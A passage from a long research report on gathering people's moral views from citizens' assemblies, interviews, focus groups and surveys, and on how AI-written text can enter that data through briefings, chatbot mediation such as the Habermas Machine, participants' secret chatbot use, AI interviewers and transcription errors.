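| Non-graduates | 6,500 | 160 | 65 | 41% |

The table is calculated on the assumption that the people invited mirror the population. If they do, 6.9% of the invited graduates volunteered, but only 2.5% of the others. The quota cancels out this difference, so before anyone replies, invited graduates and non-graduates both have a 1% chance of a seat on average (35 out of 3,500 and 65 out of 6,500).

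But within each group the chances are very unequal. A non-graduate who is keen to take part has a 41% chance, while one who would never volunteer has none. The assembly has the right number of non-graduates, but all 65 come from the 2.5% who said yes, and they may be more confident, more interested in politics or freer at weekends than the rest. An assembly on assisted dying would probably not include someone who spends every weekend nursing a dying parent, whatever its quotas.

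The example's 4% response rate is realistic. Flanigan and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that typically only 2% to 5% of those contacted are willing to take part. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, had a slightly higher response. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households in late 2019, and about 1,700 people volunteered.

Volunteers tend to be better educated than the population, and very poor people can be hard to reach. The organisers of the French convention told the Assemblée nationale that they had wanted to reflect the diversity of French society rather than obtain a statistically representative sample. They found that the lottery had largely missed the poorest people, who often had no phone. A charity, ATD Quart Monde, then separately recruited six members living in severe poverty.

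*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) also points out that an assembly can meet its quotas for women and for young people but have too few young women. The selection programs in use at the time did not guarantee each volunteer a minimum chance of selection, so someone whose combination of traits was hard to fit into the quotas might hardly ever get a seat.

In 2021, Flanigan and colleagues proposed a rule called leximin. It makes the smallest chance of selection among the volunteers as large as the quotas allow, then does the same for the next smallest, and so on. However, leximin doesn't limit the largest chances, and large differences give people a reason to lie about themselves. In the invented example, a graduate who hid her degree would raise her chance from 15% to 41%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses a rival rule,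 minimax, which makes the largest chance as small as possible. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes a lottery that is as random as the quotas permit.

Members also drop out. In France 17 missed the February vote, and two of the 30 English jurors did not vote. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes a way to choose members so that an assembly still comes close to its quotas when some leave. All these methods make the choice among volunteers fairer, but they don't show what the 95% or so who did not volunteer would have said.

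### AI in the briefing and at the table

The selection programs aren't language models and produce no text that members read. The briefing is the first point at which AI writing can enter an assembly. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* describes a test in which a researcher "interviewed" ChatGPT to see whether its answers would make good briefing material. If organisers used such material, every member would start from facts and arguments that a chatbot had selected, and listeners couldn't detect this from the members' speech.

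Researchers built a chatbot for an assembly on local democracy in a town in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany. They filled its database with information from the experts, and members could question it at any time. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) calls this the first such trial in Germany. A closed database reduces the risk that a chatbot will introduce outside arguments, but the members still read answers written by a language model.

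Members can also consult an ordinary chatbot at home between sessions. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that people who do this may arrive "with answers rather than questions". Nobody seems to have published how many members do. Few people had tried ChatGPT when the French convention took place, but by the time of the Nuffield jury, chatbots were common and members had eight weeks to use one. Organisers already survey members at the end of most assemblies, so they could easily ask whether they used a chatbot.

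The best record of how AI affects the discussion itself comes from Kirklees in northern England. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes two three-hour meetings held there in April 2026, the first without AI and the second with an AI assistant at each table. A facilitator typed in the participants' questions and read the answers aloud. A community centre had recruited the 29 participants from a group that climate policy debates seldom include, so they were not a random sample. Most were women of Pakistani background.

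In one exchange, a participant suggested asking the AI how climate change affected their area, Ravensthorpe. The facilitator read out a long answer about floods, storms, drought and damage to vegetation, which first called Ravensthorpe a suburb and later a rural area. One participant said she hadn't known, and another repeated that the place could flood. Minutes later they were writing sticky notes about river flooding and crops, using their own words for concerns the AI had supplied. The researchers recorded both the talk and the AI's answers, so in this case readers can trace where the ideas came from. Without the AI's answers, the transcript would show several residents worrying about floods, apparently from experience.

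The group with AI wrote fewer proposals, 18 against 24, partly because using the assistant slowed them down. Two council officers and a researcher scored the AI group's proposals about 37% higher on average, without knowing which group had written them. Each condition had only one small group, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people or the days. For moral data, the spread of the scores matters more than the average. The group without AI produced some very weak proposals, and the AI group produced hardly any. An official would welcome that, but researchers studying what people think also need the ideas that experts consider bad.

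AI can also moderate a discussion. The think tank Demos tested this in the London borough of Camden, where 41 residents discussed adult social care in three online sessions. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* says that a trained facilitator led part of each conversation, while in other parts the software nudged people who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had the chance to share their ideas in the parts without a facilitator. But there were silences at first, and one participant said that two others had "hardly said a word". Stanford University's online platform goes further by giving everyone in a group equal speaking time, after which they have to stop.

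Automatic moderation adds little AI writing to what people say, because speakers who are nudged still choose their own words. It mainly affects who speaks and for how long. Chwalisz and colleagues point out that some people need more time than others to make a point, and that a strict limit may cut off a personal story. Such stories are among the most useful parts of an assembly for studying moral views.

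### AI that sorts and summarises

After the discussion, someone has to turn hundreds of comments into a few themes, which AI does faster than people. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had checked. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of this use because it gave members a shared starting point that they could correct.

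They are more worried about organisers who give transcripts to a language model and present the resulting themes to members as "what you said". One facilitator told them that grouping ideas was central to the process. Members who group ideas themselves argue about whether "dignity" and "freedom of choice" are the same concern, but a model may merge the two before anyone notices that they could be different.

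CESE, which organised the French convention, used AI only after the debate had finished, when it launched a tool that answers questions from the public and legislators about the convention's work. The tool cannot have influenced the members, but a researcher who quoted its answers would be quoting a language model's account of their work.

There is still little evidence on how any of these uses affects members. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 400 Finnish university students in spring 2026. The experiment separately varied whether students used AI to learn about the issue and whether they used it to bring different viewpoints together. This design can help show which use matters more, but students discussing AI in higher education may not respond as members of an assembly on euthanasia would.

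### The Habermas Machine

The clearest case of AI writing a group's statement comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. The group's members never spoke to one another. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The experiments included 5,734 adults in the UK.

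A typical group of five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately typed an opinion, on average 65 words long. A language model used these opinions to write many possible group statements. A second model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and showed the group the top-ranked statements. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements for another vote.

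To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator. The mediator also wrote a statement and earned a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

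The process also changed opinions. The researchers measured agreement in each group as the gap between the percentages on either side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but it didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. At the end of each round, participants said whether their original text or the final group statement, which AI had written, better expressed their current view. They chose the group statement in about two-thirds of rounds.

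This result makes the statements hard to classify as moral data. The members supplied the opinions, corrected the draft and said that the final statement represented them, so it is more plausibly their view than a speech that an aide drafted with a chatbot. Yet none of them wrote it, and the system selected its wording because they were likely to approve of it. A researcher can use the statement as evidence of what five people would accept. The typed opinions are better evidence of how they think, provided the participants wrote them without a chatbot.

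Most of the participants came from an online recruitment service. But for a "virtual citizens' assembly" in April and May 2023, the Sortition Foundation, which organises lotteries for real assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions and did not hear from experts. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements explained the shifts, but they could test this on only nine questions.

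Critics have mostly objected to the aim of reaching consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may hide a disagreement that the members would have been right to keep. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that the machine did not ignore minorities. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average, and by the researchers' measure their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

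A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), suggests that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities still more influence. This would be easy to do, and it means that "the group's view" depends partly on a setting the designers choose. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate in people's place, which would save people time but leave no human discussion to study.

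AI mediation may also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that announces an AI mediator could therefore lose some of the people whose speech is least likely to show AI's influence, and the usual quotas would not replace them.

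### Table talk, testimony and the final text

Recordings of small-group talk are the assembly material least exposed to AI writing, as long as no AI assistant is used in the discussion. Members answer people who have just disagreed with them, and a facilitator would notice someone reading from a phone. The briefing and anything members learned from a chatbot at home can still influence what they say. Researchers can partly allow for this by keeping the briefing papers and checking which arguments in the transcript already appear in them.

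Personal testimony varies more in how likely it is to contain AI writing. A member who tells her table how her father died is probably composing the story as she speaks. Invited witnesses are more likely to have written theirs beforehand, possibly with a chatbot, as victims can in court. Chwalisz and colleagues describe such testimony, from people affected by abortion law, as one of the most consequential moments of an earlier Irish assembly. Written testimonies like those in the French annex are more exposed to AI writing than either, although that report appeared in April 2023, before writing with AI had become common.

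The final text is the part of an assembly's record most likely to contain AI writing. Many people have worked on this typed document, and they may have used AI to group the ideas, draft the recommendations or polish the wording. It also leaves a lot out. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025) used language models to trace ideas through the transcripts of an in-person assembly, and found what seemed to be large gaps between the ideas members voiced and the final output. Some of the gap may come from the models' mistakes in matching ideas, but an assembly has to discard most of what its members say, and a lone objection or an angry remark is unlikely to reach the final text.

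Organisers always publish the final text but often keep the table discussions private. People may speak more freely about a parent's death, for example, if they know strangers won't hear it. A film of an assembly is a partial substitute, but it shows only the scenes an editor chose.

### Informed opinion and public opinion

Even if a researcher obtains the recordings, and the members matched the population well when they arrived, it is unclear whether the members still represent the population by the last day. By then, unlike nearly all other citizens, they have heard experts, read the evidence and argued with people they would never otherwise have met.

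Supporters of deliberation reply that this is its purpose. Many people who answer a poll on assisted dying have never thought about it for long, so the poll records whatever comes to mind. Some may not know that patients can already refuse life-prolonging treatment. An assembly is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and the facts, and a legislature about to change the law has good reason to want to know that. The Nuffield Council claims more modestly in its 2026 briefing that polls capture what people think, while its jury explored how and why they come to think it.

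The main objection is that no way of informing people is neutral. Somebody chooses the experts, their speaking order and the questions, and different choices might have led to a different vote. Care Not Killing (2024), which campaigns against assisted dying, complained that the Nuffield Council's director used to run a charity linked to a group that campaigns for it. The complaint doesn't show that the briefing was slanted, but jurors' conclusions are only as balanced as what they heard. An article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire criticised France's earlier climate convention more broadly, questioning how large a part the lottery had played and whether the diversity criteria were the right ones for finding out what the French people wanted.

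Assemblies are also small. Even if the 28 English jurors had been a random sample, a vote of 20 out of 28 (71%) would be consistent with support of between about 54% and 88% among similarly informed people. A survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

Considered and unprompted opinion can be close or far apart. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist who helped oversee the French convention, told Democracy Technologies that in polls more than 80% of the French supported the option of assisted dying. After 27 days, 75.6% of the convention's voters did, which is not very different given that the questions were not identical. In the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, by contrast, support rose by 12 to 15 points on questions about prisons and asylum, after about 15 minutes on each.

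A test of whether a language model judges as people ordinarily do should compare its answers with what participants said before the briefing. Deliberative polls record those opinions, but most assemblies don't. Someone deciding what a model ought to say about assisted dying might reasonably prefer the views of people who have spent weeks on the question. In that case, the members' reasons and the conditions they attached are more useful than the percentage who voted yes.

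## Interviews and focus groups

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. In an interview, one person answers questions, and the interviewer follows up on anything vague or surprising. In a focus group, a moderator puts questions to several people, who also respond to each other. The researcher chooses the topic, so nearly all of a recording can be about a moral question, and the participants speak only for themselves. But many of these conversations moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a participant at home can have a chatbot open during the call.

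### What a participant can consult unseen

How easily someone can get help during the conversation depends mostly on where it takes place.

| Setting | What a participant could consult unseen | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Almost nothing, short of a hidden earpiece or smart glasses | Odd pauses |
| Telephone | A screen, notes or another person in the room | Typing sounds, delays, the rhythm of reading aloud |
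| Video | A window beside the call, a second screen or a phone out of shot | Eye movements, delays, the rhythm of reading aloud |
| Typed chat | Anything, and the participant can paste it in | Speed, or a sudden change of style |

A telephone interviewer can't see the participant's eyes, so someone who reads from a screen is harder to catch than on video. But a pollster who calls without warning gives people no time to prepare. Researchers usually arrange longer interviews in advance and describe the topic in the invitation, so a participant can rehearse with a chatbot at home. Meeting in person almost completely prevents live prompting, but it doesn't prevent rehearsal or uptake.

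Nobody seems to have measured how often people use AI in telephone or in-person interviews. The available evidence is about typed chat and video.

### Nine people who typed

The figure that people cite for AI use in focus groups comes from typed answers. *Participant Use of Artificial Intelligence in Online Focus Groups* (Stafford, Preston and Pike, 2024) describes 12 groups held on Zoom in May and June 2023 about how hunger and fullness made people feel about their bodies. The researchers encouraged all 78 participants to use a microphone, but 42 typed at least one answer in the chat box. The researchers asked ChatGPT the same six questions and compared its answers with the typed ones. They identified nine people as possible chatbot users because their answers were, on average, at least 10% similar to ChatGPT's.

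The nine were 21% of the 42 participants who typed. The study gives no estimate for those who spoke, so the 21% can't be applied to focus group participants in general. Six of the nine were in the same group, and without that session the figure would have been much lower.

The similarity score is also a weak test. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to the length of the longer text, so it depends heavily on how much someone wrote. If ChatGPT's answer has 1,500 characters, a 60-character reply can score at most 4%, even if the participant copied it from ChatGPT. A 300-character reply can pass 10% without any copying, because most of its letters will occur in the same order somewhere in the longer text. High scores may therefore reflect longer replies.

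Other signs were stronger evidence of chatbot use. One participant took 21 seconds to read a question and send 37 correctly punctuated words, about twice the average speed for copying text. Several used American spelling, although the study was open only to people living in the UK. Another participant wrote fluently about self-compassion but did not reply when the interviewer asked why listening to the body mattered. Some of the nine had almost certainly used a chatbot, but the true number among the 42 could be higher or lower than nine.

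Requiring everyone to speak would stop people pasting in answers, but it would also change who takes part. Stafford and colleagues point out that some people type because they have a stammer or social anxiety, or don't want their family to overhear. Some participants in their groups feared that others would recognise their voices. In a study of shame or abuse, these may be the people a researcher most needs to hear from. Others may use a chatbot because English is their second language and they want help describing a real experience.

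### Scripts read aloud

Spoken answers may not be in the participant's own words. Researchers at Data & Society, a US research institute, set out to interview Americans who used chatbots to look after their mental health. *Chatbots in Disguise* (Singh, Garofalo et al., 2025) reports that participants talked confidently about "coping skills" but could not explain how they used the chatbots. Some kept their cameras off, and sometimes the time of day visible on screen did not match where the person claimed to live.

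After nearly 25 minutes of questions, the researchers told one man they would pay him either way and asked him to be honest. He admitted he hardly used chatbots for his mental health. He said that people like him read the recruitment notice, ask ChatGPT to act as the kind of person the researchers want, and study the questions and answers it produces. Some keep this script next to the screen and read it out word for word.

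This is one man's account, and Singh and colleagues don't report how many participants did the same. Still, it describes a serious problem for data on moral views. If a study of abortion recruited religious nurses, an impostor could recite ChatGPT's description of a religious nurse's beliefs. The transcript would then contain a coherent moral view that nobody in the conversation held and that might well confirm a stereotype.

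Paid studies that advertise openly online are the most exposed to AI-written answers. *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI*, a paper presented at an education conference in April 2026, describes interviews with Black residents about how a city university dealt with their communities. An online flyer drew more than 800 sign-ups, and some participants used ChatGPT to ask about the study and to generate their interview answers. The abstract does not report how many did so, and the number of sign-ups does not measure AI use, since some people may just have wanted to take part.

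*Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* (2026) describes similar trouble in US health studies that paid participants $50. In one, several members of online focus groups in Los Angeles refused to turn on their cameras or showed only a black screen. Some would not speak and instead typed answers that matched web pages or looked AI-generated. The researchers ended one session early.

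At the study's South Dakota site, which recruited Native Americans, staff became suspicious of emails that included the phrase "I identify as American Indian". A colleague who belonged to a local tribe explained that people there usually name their tribe instead. Staff can use such local knowledge to spot impostors when software can't, though they could also exclude a genuine participant who phrases things unusually.

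Impostors can also get past professional recruiters. *Why human expertise remains essential in qualitative research*, an article in the market research magazine Quirk's, describes a video interview in which the participant's gender and ethnicity did not match the recruiter's records. The researchers then had the recruiter check everyone else, and every participant they had suspected proved to be a fraud.

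Follow-up questions are a good defence against a script, because an interviewee reading from one has to invent whatever it doesn't cover. Live prompting weakens this defence. Built In, a website about technology jobs, describes apps that transcribe an interviewer's questions and produce answers during the conversation, which a candidate can read from a phone, a second monitor or a see-through panel laid over the video call.

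The figures on how often people secretly use AI in interviews come from job interviews. In a 2025 survey by Blind, an anonymous networking app for professionals, 20% of US workers said they had done so. Fabric, a company cited by Glider AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem, flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. A flag is not proof, and we can't infer much about research interviews from either figure. Job candidates have a salary to gain and often have to answer factual questions, whereas most people can say what they think of a neighbour's affair without help. Professional participants like the man Singh and colleagues interviewed have more reason to use AI, because they pretend to have had experiences they haven't.

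Stafford and colleagues point out that a participant who reads a chatbot's answer silently and then gives its main points from memory is harder to catch than one who reads it aloud. A long silence before the participant speaks may be a clue.

Meeting in person is the obvious remedy, but no one seems to have counted how many researchers have gone back to it. The Los Angeles team kept its online groups but added a verification call and required participants to appear on camera and participate fully to be paid. These steps make it harder for an impostor to take part, but they don't prevent a real participant from glancing at a second screen. As a useful check, Stafford and colleagues suggest holding some groups in person to see whether the findings differ.

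### What speaking changes

Even without AI, people answer differently when they speak than when they type. The best evidence comes from *We Need to Talk* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza, 2024), which randomly assigned people in three online surveys in Italy in 2023 to type or record their answers to open-ended questions. The surveys were about artificial intelligence, pensions and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The researchers collected 7,766 of these answers, excluding typed gibberish and silent recordings.

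Typed answers averaged about 11 words and spoken ones about 25. The table shows this and other differences.

| Measure | Spoken compared with typed | Average, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | +13.9 | 17.1 |
| Uses the pronoun "I" (*io*) | +5 percentage points | 3% |
| Has a verb in the first person singular | +13 points | 27% |
| Mentions personal experience | +3 points | 8% |
| Expresses feelings or opinions rather than facts | +5 points | 83% |
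| Highly informative | +9 points | 16% |

The pronoun is a meaningful sign because Italian speakers can leave it out and mostly use it to stress their own point of view. The last three rows depend on ratings by OpenAI's models. The researchers instructed the model rating informativeness to ignore the length of answers, but length may still have affected its ratings.

Spoken answers also had a simpler vocabulary, with more repeated words, partly because they were longer. One of the two measures was the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which usually falls as a text gets longer because words like "the" and "is" recur.

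Galasso and colleagues suggest that speech is closer to a person's first thought. Someone who types can revise a sentence while writing it, but someone who records has to start again to change anything. This is an advantage for researchers who want spontaneous moral reactions and a drawback for those who want considered views.

One question, about the age at which people should be allowed to retire, was close to a moral one. People who spoke were less likely than people who typed to propose a single rule for everyone, and more likely to say that the age should depend on someone's occupation or circumstances, an argument about fairness that a shorter answer might have left out.

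The main weakness of the trials is that many people did not want to speak. Among people assigned to type, 98% finished the survey, compared with 65% of those assigned to record. Men, people who had not retired and people comfortable with technology were somewhat more likely to stay in the recording group. Those who stayed may also have been more talkative, but the researchers could not check this.

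As a rough calculation of how much this could matter, suppose 100 people are assigned to speak, 65 finish, and another 33 would have finished if they had been allowed to type. If those 33 had spoken only five words each, the average spoken answer would fall from 25 words to about 18, still well above the typed average of 11, so speaking almost certainly makes answers longer. Its effect on how often people mention personal experience is less certain. Roughly 10% of spoken answers and 7% of typed ones do so, but if none of the 33 had, the spoken figure would also be about 7%. The difference could therefore partly reflect who agrees to speak.

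### Pressure to give an acceptable answer

People in these trials spoke to a machine. When a person asks the questions, participants may also care what that person thinks of their answers. Researchers call this social desirability bias, and moral topics are especially prone to it. *Responding as Expected?* (Szeitl, Ságvári and Messing, 2026) cites research from the 1990s in which people were more willing to admit to illegal drug use on a questionnaire they filled in themselves than to an interviewer. The gap between the numbers of sexual partners reported by men and women was also smaller on the questionnaire.

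The European Social Survey (ESS), which has measured attitudes across Europe since 2002, provides newer evidence. In Finland, about 1,570 people answered its questions face to face in the round that began in 2021. Soon afterwards, about 1,530 people from a separate random sample answered the same questions online or on paper. Those who answered online or on paper were less favourable towards immigration, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 for whether it is good for the country, after adjustment for gender, age and education. They were also less accepting of gay men and lesbians, but only by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

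The Finnish results fit the idea that people tone down intolerant views in front of an interviewer, but they don't prove it, because different kinds of people may have agreed to take part in each survey. Some of those who answered alone were also less careful. In that group, 17% gave the same answer to all three immigration questions, compared with 9% of those who had an interviewer.

The socially acceptable answer varies by country. In Hungary the government has campaigned against both immigrants and gay rights, so a tolerant person may hesitate to speak openly to a stranger. Szeitl and colleagues compared two face-to-face rounds of the ESS there with two self-completed surveys held about a year after each. Answers about both groups differed between the two methods even after they weighted the samples to match the population on gender, age and education. They acknowledge that they cannot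 separate the interviewer's influence from differences in who responded.

Answers can also depend on who the interviewer is. Szeitl and colleagues cite a study in which interviewers' own happiness accounted for a significant part of the variation in respondents' reported happiness. Focus group participants have each other to impress as well as the moderator, and those who live near each other may have to meet again.

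The privacy that lets people admit to an unpopular opinion also lets them consult a chatbot. Some surveys address this by having an interviewer hand over a tablet for the most sensitive questions and look away while the respondent answers. This protects candour and keeps AI out of the answers, but respondents usually tick boxes instead of speaking.

### When the interviewer is an AI

Some researchers now have a language model ask the questions, which could introduce AI influence into the interviews if the model's questions change people's answers.

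Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested this in December 2024 with 2,243 paid participants in the United States. Everyone typed. The topics were tariffs and whether undocumented immigrants should be able to stay legally if they meet certain requirements. The researchers assigned people at random to one of five versions:

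- multiple-choice questions only
- multiple-choice questions, each followed by "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- multiple-choice questions, each followed by an AI interview
- AI interviews, each followed by a multiple-choice question
- AI interviews only

The AI could ask up to three follow-up questions on each topic. Its instructions were to probe for specific reasons, ask for clarification of vague answers and avoid leading questions. People who talked to it gave longer and more specific reasons than those who did not. They were no less satisfied with the survey, although the version that began with the AI interview took a median of about 14 minutes, compared with about 6 for the multiple-choice version.

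The AI interview also seemed to affect opinions. People who had chosen an answer and then explained it to the AI gave more extreme answers when the survey repeated the question, such as "strongly agree" instead of "agree". Austin and colleagues had suggested beforehand that people might look for reasons to support what they had already said. A human interviewer who asked the same follow-up questions might have had a similar effect, but the experiment did not include one. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring people's opinions before the interview and using the interview only to learn their reasons.

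Anthropic ran the largest AI interview project so far, collecting answers from nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object that an AI interviewer follows fixed instructions, whereas a human interviewer also responds to tone and manner. They argue that people decide what to reveal partly based on who is asking. Someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer with a similar background.

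They also point out that Anthropic did not publish the instructions its AI used to write follow-up questions, which is a problem for anyone who reuses the answers. If thousands of people mention fairness, a reader needs to know whether the AI raised it first. Publishing each question with its answer would largely solve this.

Cotter and colleagues offer arguments rather than measurements, and the absence of a human listener could also help people be candid. A person might admit to a machine that they have never forgiven their mother because nobody is there to be shocked. None of these studies tested this with moral questions. If the interview is in writing, nobody is there to notice a participant pasting in a chatbot's replies either, and both sides of the transcript could then be written by language models.

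### Who gets interviewed

Focus groups are usually small, and their members are rarely a representative sample of any population. Stafford and colleagues recruited through Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and posters around their university. Of the 1,022 people who opened the sign-up survey, 489 left an email address and 78 attended a group. Among those who gave their age, the average was 26 for people with an eating disorder, 28 for people with a gastric disorder and 23 for people with neither. An unrepresentative sample may not matter to a researcher who wants to learn how people describe an experience, but it does matter if a model's developer treats the answers as the views of the British public.

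Oral historians interview people about their lives, often to preserve memories of a war, a strike or a neighbourhood. They seek out people who were there or accept volunteers, who tend to have a story they want to tell. The interviews can last for hours and are full of particular names and places, so an impostor using a script would soon run out of material. They contain much blame, regret and forgiveness. But they can't show how common these views are, and interviewees may not have agreed to any use beyond the archive.

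A probability sample is the standard way to find out how common a view is. Researchers draw names or addresses at random from the whole population and send an interviewer to each home. Every person has a known chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. Many of those selected still refuse or are never at home. The response rate in the two Hungarian face-to-face surveys was 41%, which is low enough to allow considerable bias but far above the 2% to 5% who typically agree to join a citizens' assembly.

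Randomly selected people interviewed at home are also unlikely to give AI-written answers. They did not answer an advertisement, have no reputation to build, and are sitting opposite an interviewer who would notice them using a phone. The interviewer has come to a particular address, so a stranger abroad could not easily take the respondent's place.

### Surveys that are giving up the interviewer

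Large surveys are nevertheless moving away from face-to-face interviews, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The European Social Survey (ESS) used only face-to-face interviews in its first nine rounds, from 2002 to 2018. Nine countries switched to self-completed questionnaires during the pandemic, and the results were good enough that the ESS General Assembly endorsed a permanent change in May 2022. The ESS's *Data Collection* explains that response rates to face-to-face interviews had been falling, some countries were running short of good interviewers, and the quality of self-completed data was improving.

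The European Social Survey is moving from interviews to self-completion, and its current round, for 2025–26, uses both. Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026), in *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, expected 31 countries to take part, 28 of which would use interviewers for half of the sample and online or paper questionnaires for the other half. From the 2027–28 round, every country will use self-completion only.

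In the British half-and-half design, interviewers still visit some of the people assigned to self-completion, but they do not ask them the survey questions. They go to addresses that have not responded to the letters, ask the residents again to take part and leave a paper questionnaire, according to UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026).

The bridge round randomly assigns half of each country's sample to each method, so it should measure the effect of removing the interviewer much better than the Hungarian comparison could. The organisers planned to release the data in two batches, in November 2026 and April 2027.

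Switching from face-to-face interviews to self-completion does not necessarily make the samples worse. *Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany* (Schanze, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found that Germany's self-completion round during the pandemic had a much higher response rate than the face-to-face rounds before and after, with only small differences in how well the samples matched the population. But in early results from the bridge round, Hanson and colleagues report that in many countries self-completion over-represents educated people more than interviews do, and reaches too few non-citizens.

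It also shuts out people who cannot read well or have certain disabilities. After criticism, the organisers will let interviewers help people who could not otherwise take part in the 2027–28 round. They guess that 2% or 3% of respondents may ask for help.

The European Values Study, which has run since 1981, began its latest wave in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*. The Swiss survey used both interviews and an online questionnaire in 2017 but is entirely online in 2026, according to *EVS in a nutshell*, a page from FORS, the Swiss centre that runs it.

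The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is meant to cover more than 80 countries, with questions on ethical norms, religion and migration (World Values Survey, 2025). IPSA's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire* described a plan for some national teams to interview face to face and others to use self-completion or a mixture. Indonesia is among the countries that kept interviewers. One of them, quoted by WVS Indonesia, said she had doubted her ability to meet strangers and visit unfamiliar places. Differences between two countries' answers in this wave may therefore reflect differences in method as well as values.

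Without an interviewer, respondents can ask a chatbot what to answer or have an AI agent fill in the whole questionnaire. The risk is probably smaller than on websites that pay for each survey, because the invitation goes to one selected person or household and most questions take only a few seconds to answer. Using AI is even less convenient with a paper questionnaire.

Face-to-face surveys never recorded much speech, so their decline is a smaller loss for researchers who want speech than it may seem. Respondents mostly choose from a list, and the World Values Survey usually has no open-ended questions. An interviewer who asks whether euthanasia can be justified writes down a number from 1 to 10 and usually doesn't record any explanation the respondent adds. But the surveys paid for networks of trained interviewers who could reach a random sample of homes. Researchers could have added two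 or three open questions to those visits and recorded the answers, and this will become harder and more expensive as the networks shrink.

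## Turning recordings into transcripts

Researchers rarely study sound itself. They search, count and quote transcripts, and software now writes the first draft of many of these.

In an invented example, a focus group discusses a nurse who told a dying man that his son was on the way, although the son had refused to come. The moderator asks whether the nurse did wrong. Ruth, a participant, answers, "I, um... I wouldn't say she was wrong to lie to him", pausing for four seconds after "um". She declines to blame the nurse but doesn't say that the lie was right, and the pause suggests that she finds the question difficult.

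The table gives one possible mistake at each step between Ruth's answer and a researcher's desk, assuming that the earlier steps went well.

| Step | Possible mistake | What the record then contains | Ruth's apparent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A cough covers the end of "wouldn't" | "I, um... I would— say she was wrong to lie to him." | Unclear, and no later step can recover it |
| Speech recognition | The software writes "would" and drops the hesitation | "I would say she was wrong to lie to him." | She blames the nurse |
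| Speaker labelling | The software gives the sentence to the moderator | Moderator: "I wouldn't say she was wrong to lie to him." | None, and the moderator seems to be leading the group |
| Editing | An editor removes the "um", the pause and the restart | "I would not say that she was wrong to lie to him." | She is sure of her answer |
| Summary | A language model paraphrases | "Ruth felt that the nurse was right to lie." | She approves of the lie |

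A reader might notice the reversed verdict if Ruth's next sentence was "I'd have done the same," but nobody reading the edited version would suspect she had hesitated.

### Misheard words

Automatic speech recognition is software that turns recorded speech into text. Developers usually judge it by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Without the "um" and the repeated "I", Ruth's sentence has ten words, so getting one word wrong gives an error rate of 10%. The rate is the same whether the software writes "would" for "wouldn't", which reverses the meaning, or "them" for "him", which hardly matters. Testers also commonly remove "um" and "uh" before comparing the software's transcript with the correct one, so deleting a hesitation doesn't raise the error rate.

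Error rates can be low in good conditions. Ireland's Courts Service tested an AI transcription system on audio from courthouses around the country and checked more than 30,000 words by hand. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports 585 errors, which the service described as a 2.2% rate, although the published counts imply slightly less than 2%. Poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. At 2.2%, the transcript of a 10,000-word focus group would contain about 220 errors. Most would be harmless, but the rate doesn't show how many would change the meaning, as losing a "not" would.

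### Words that nobody spoke

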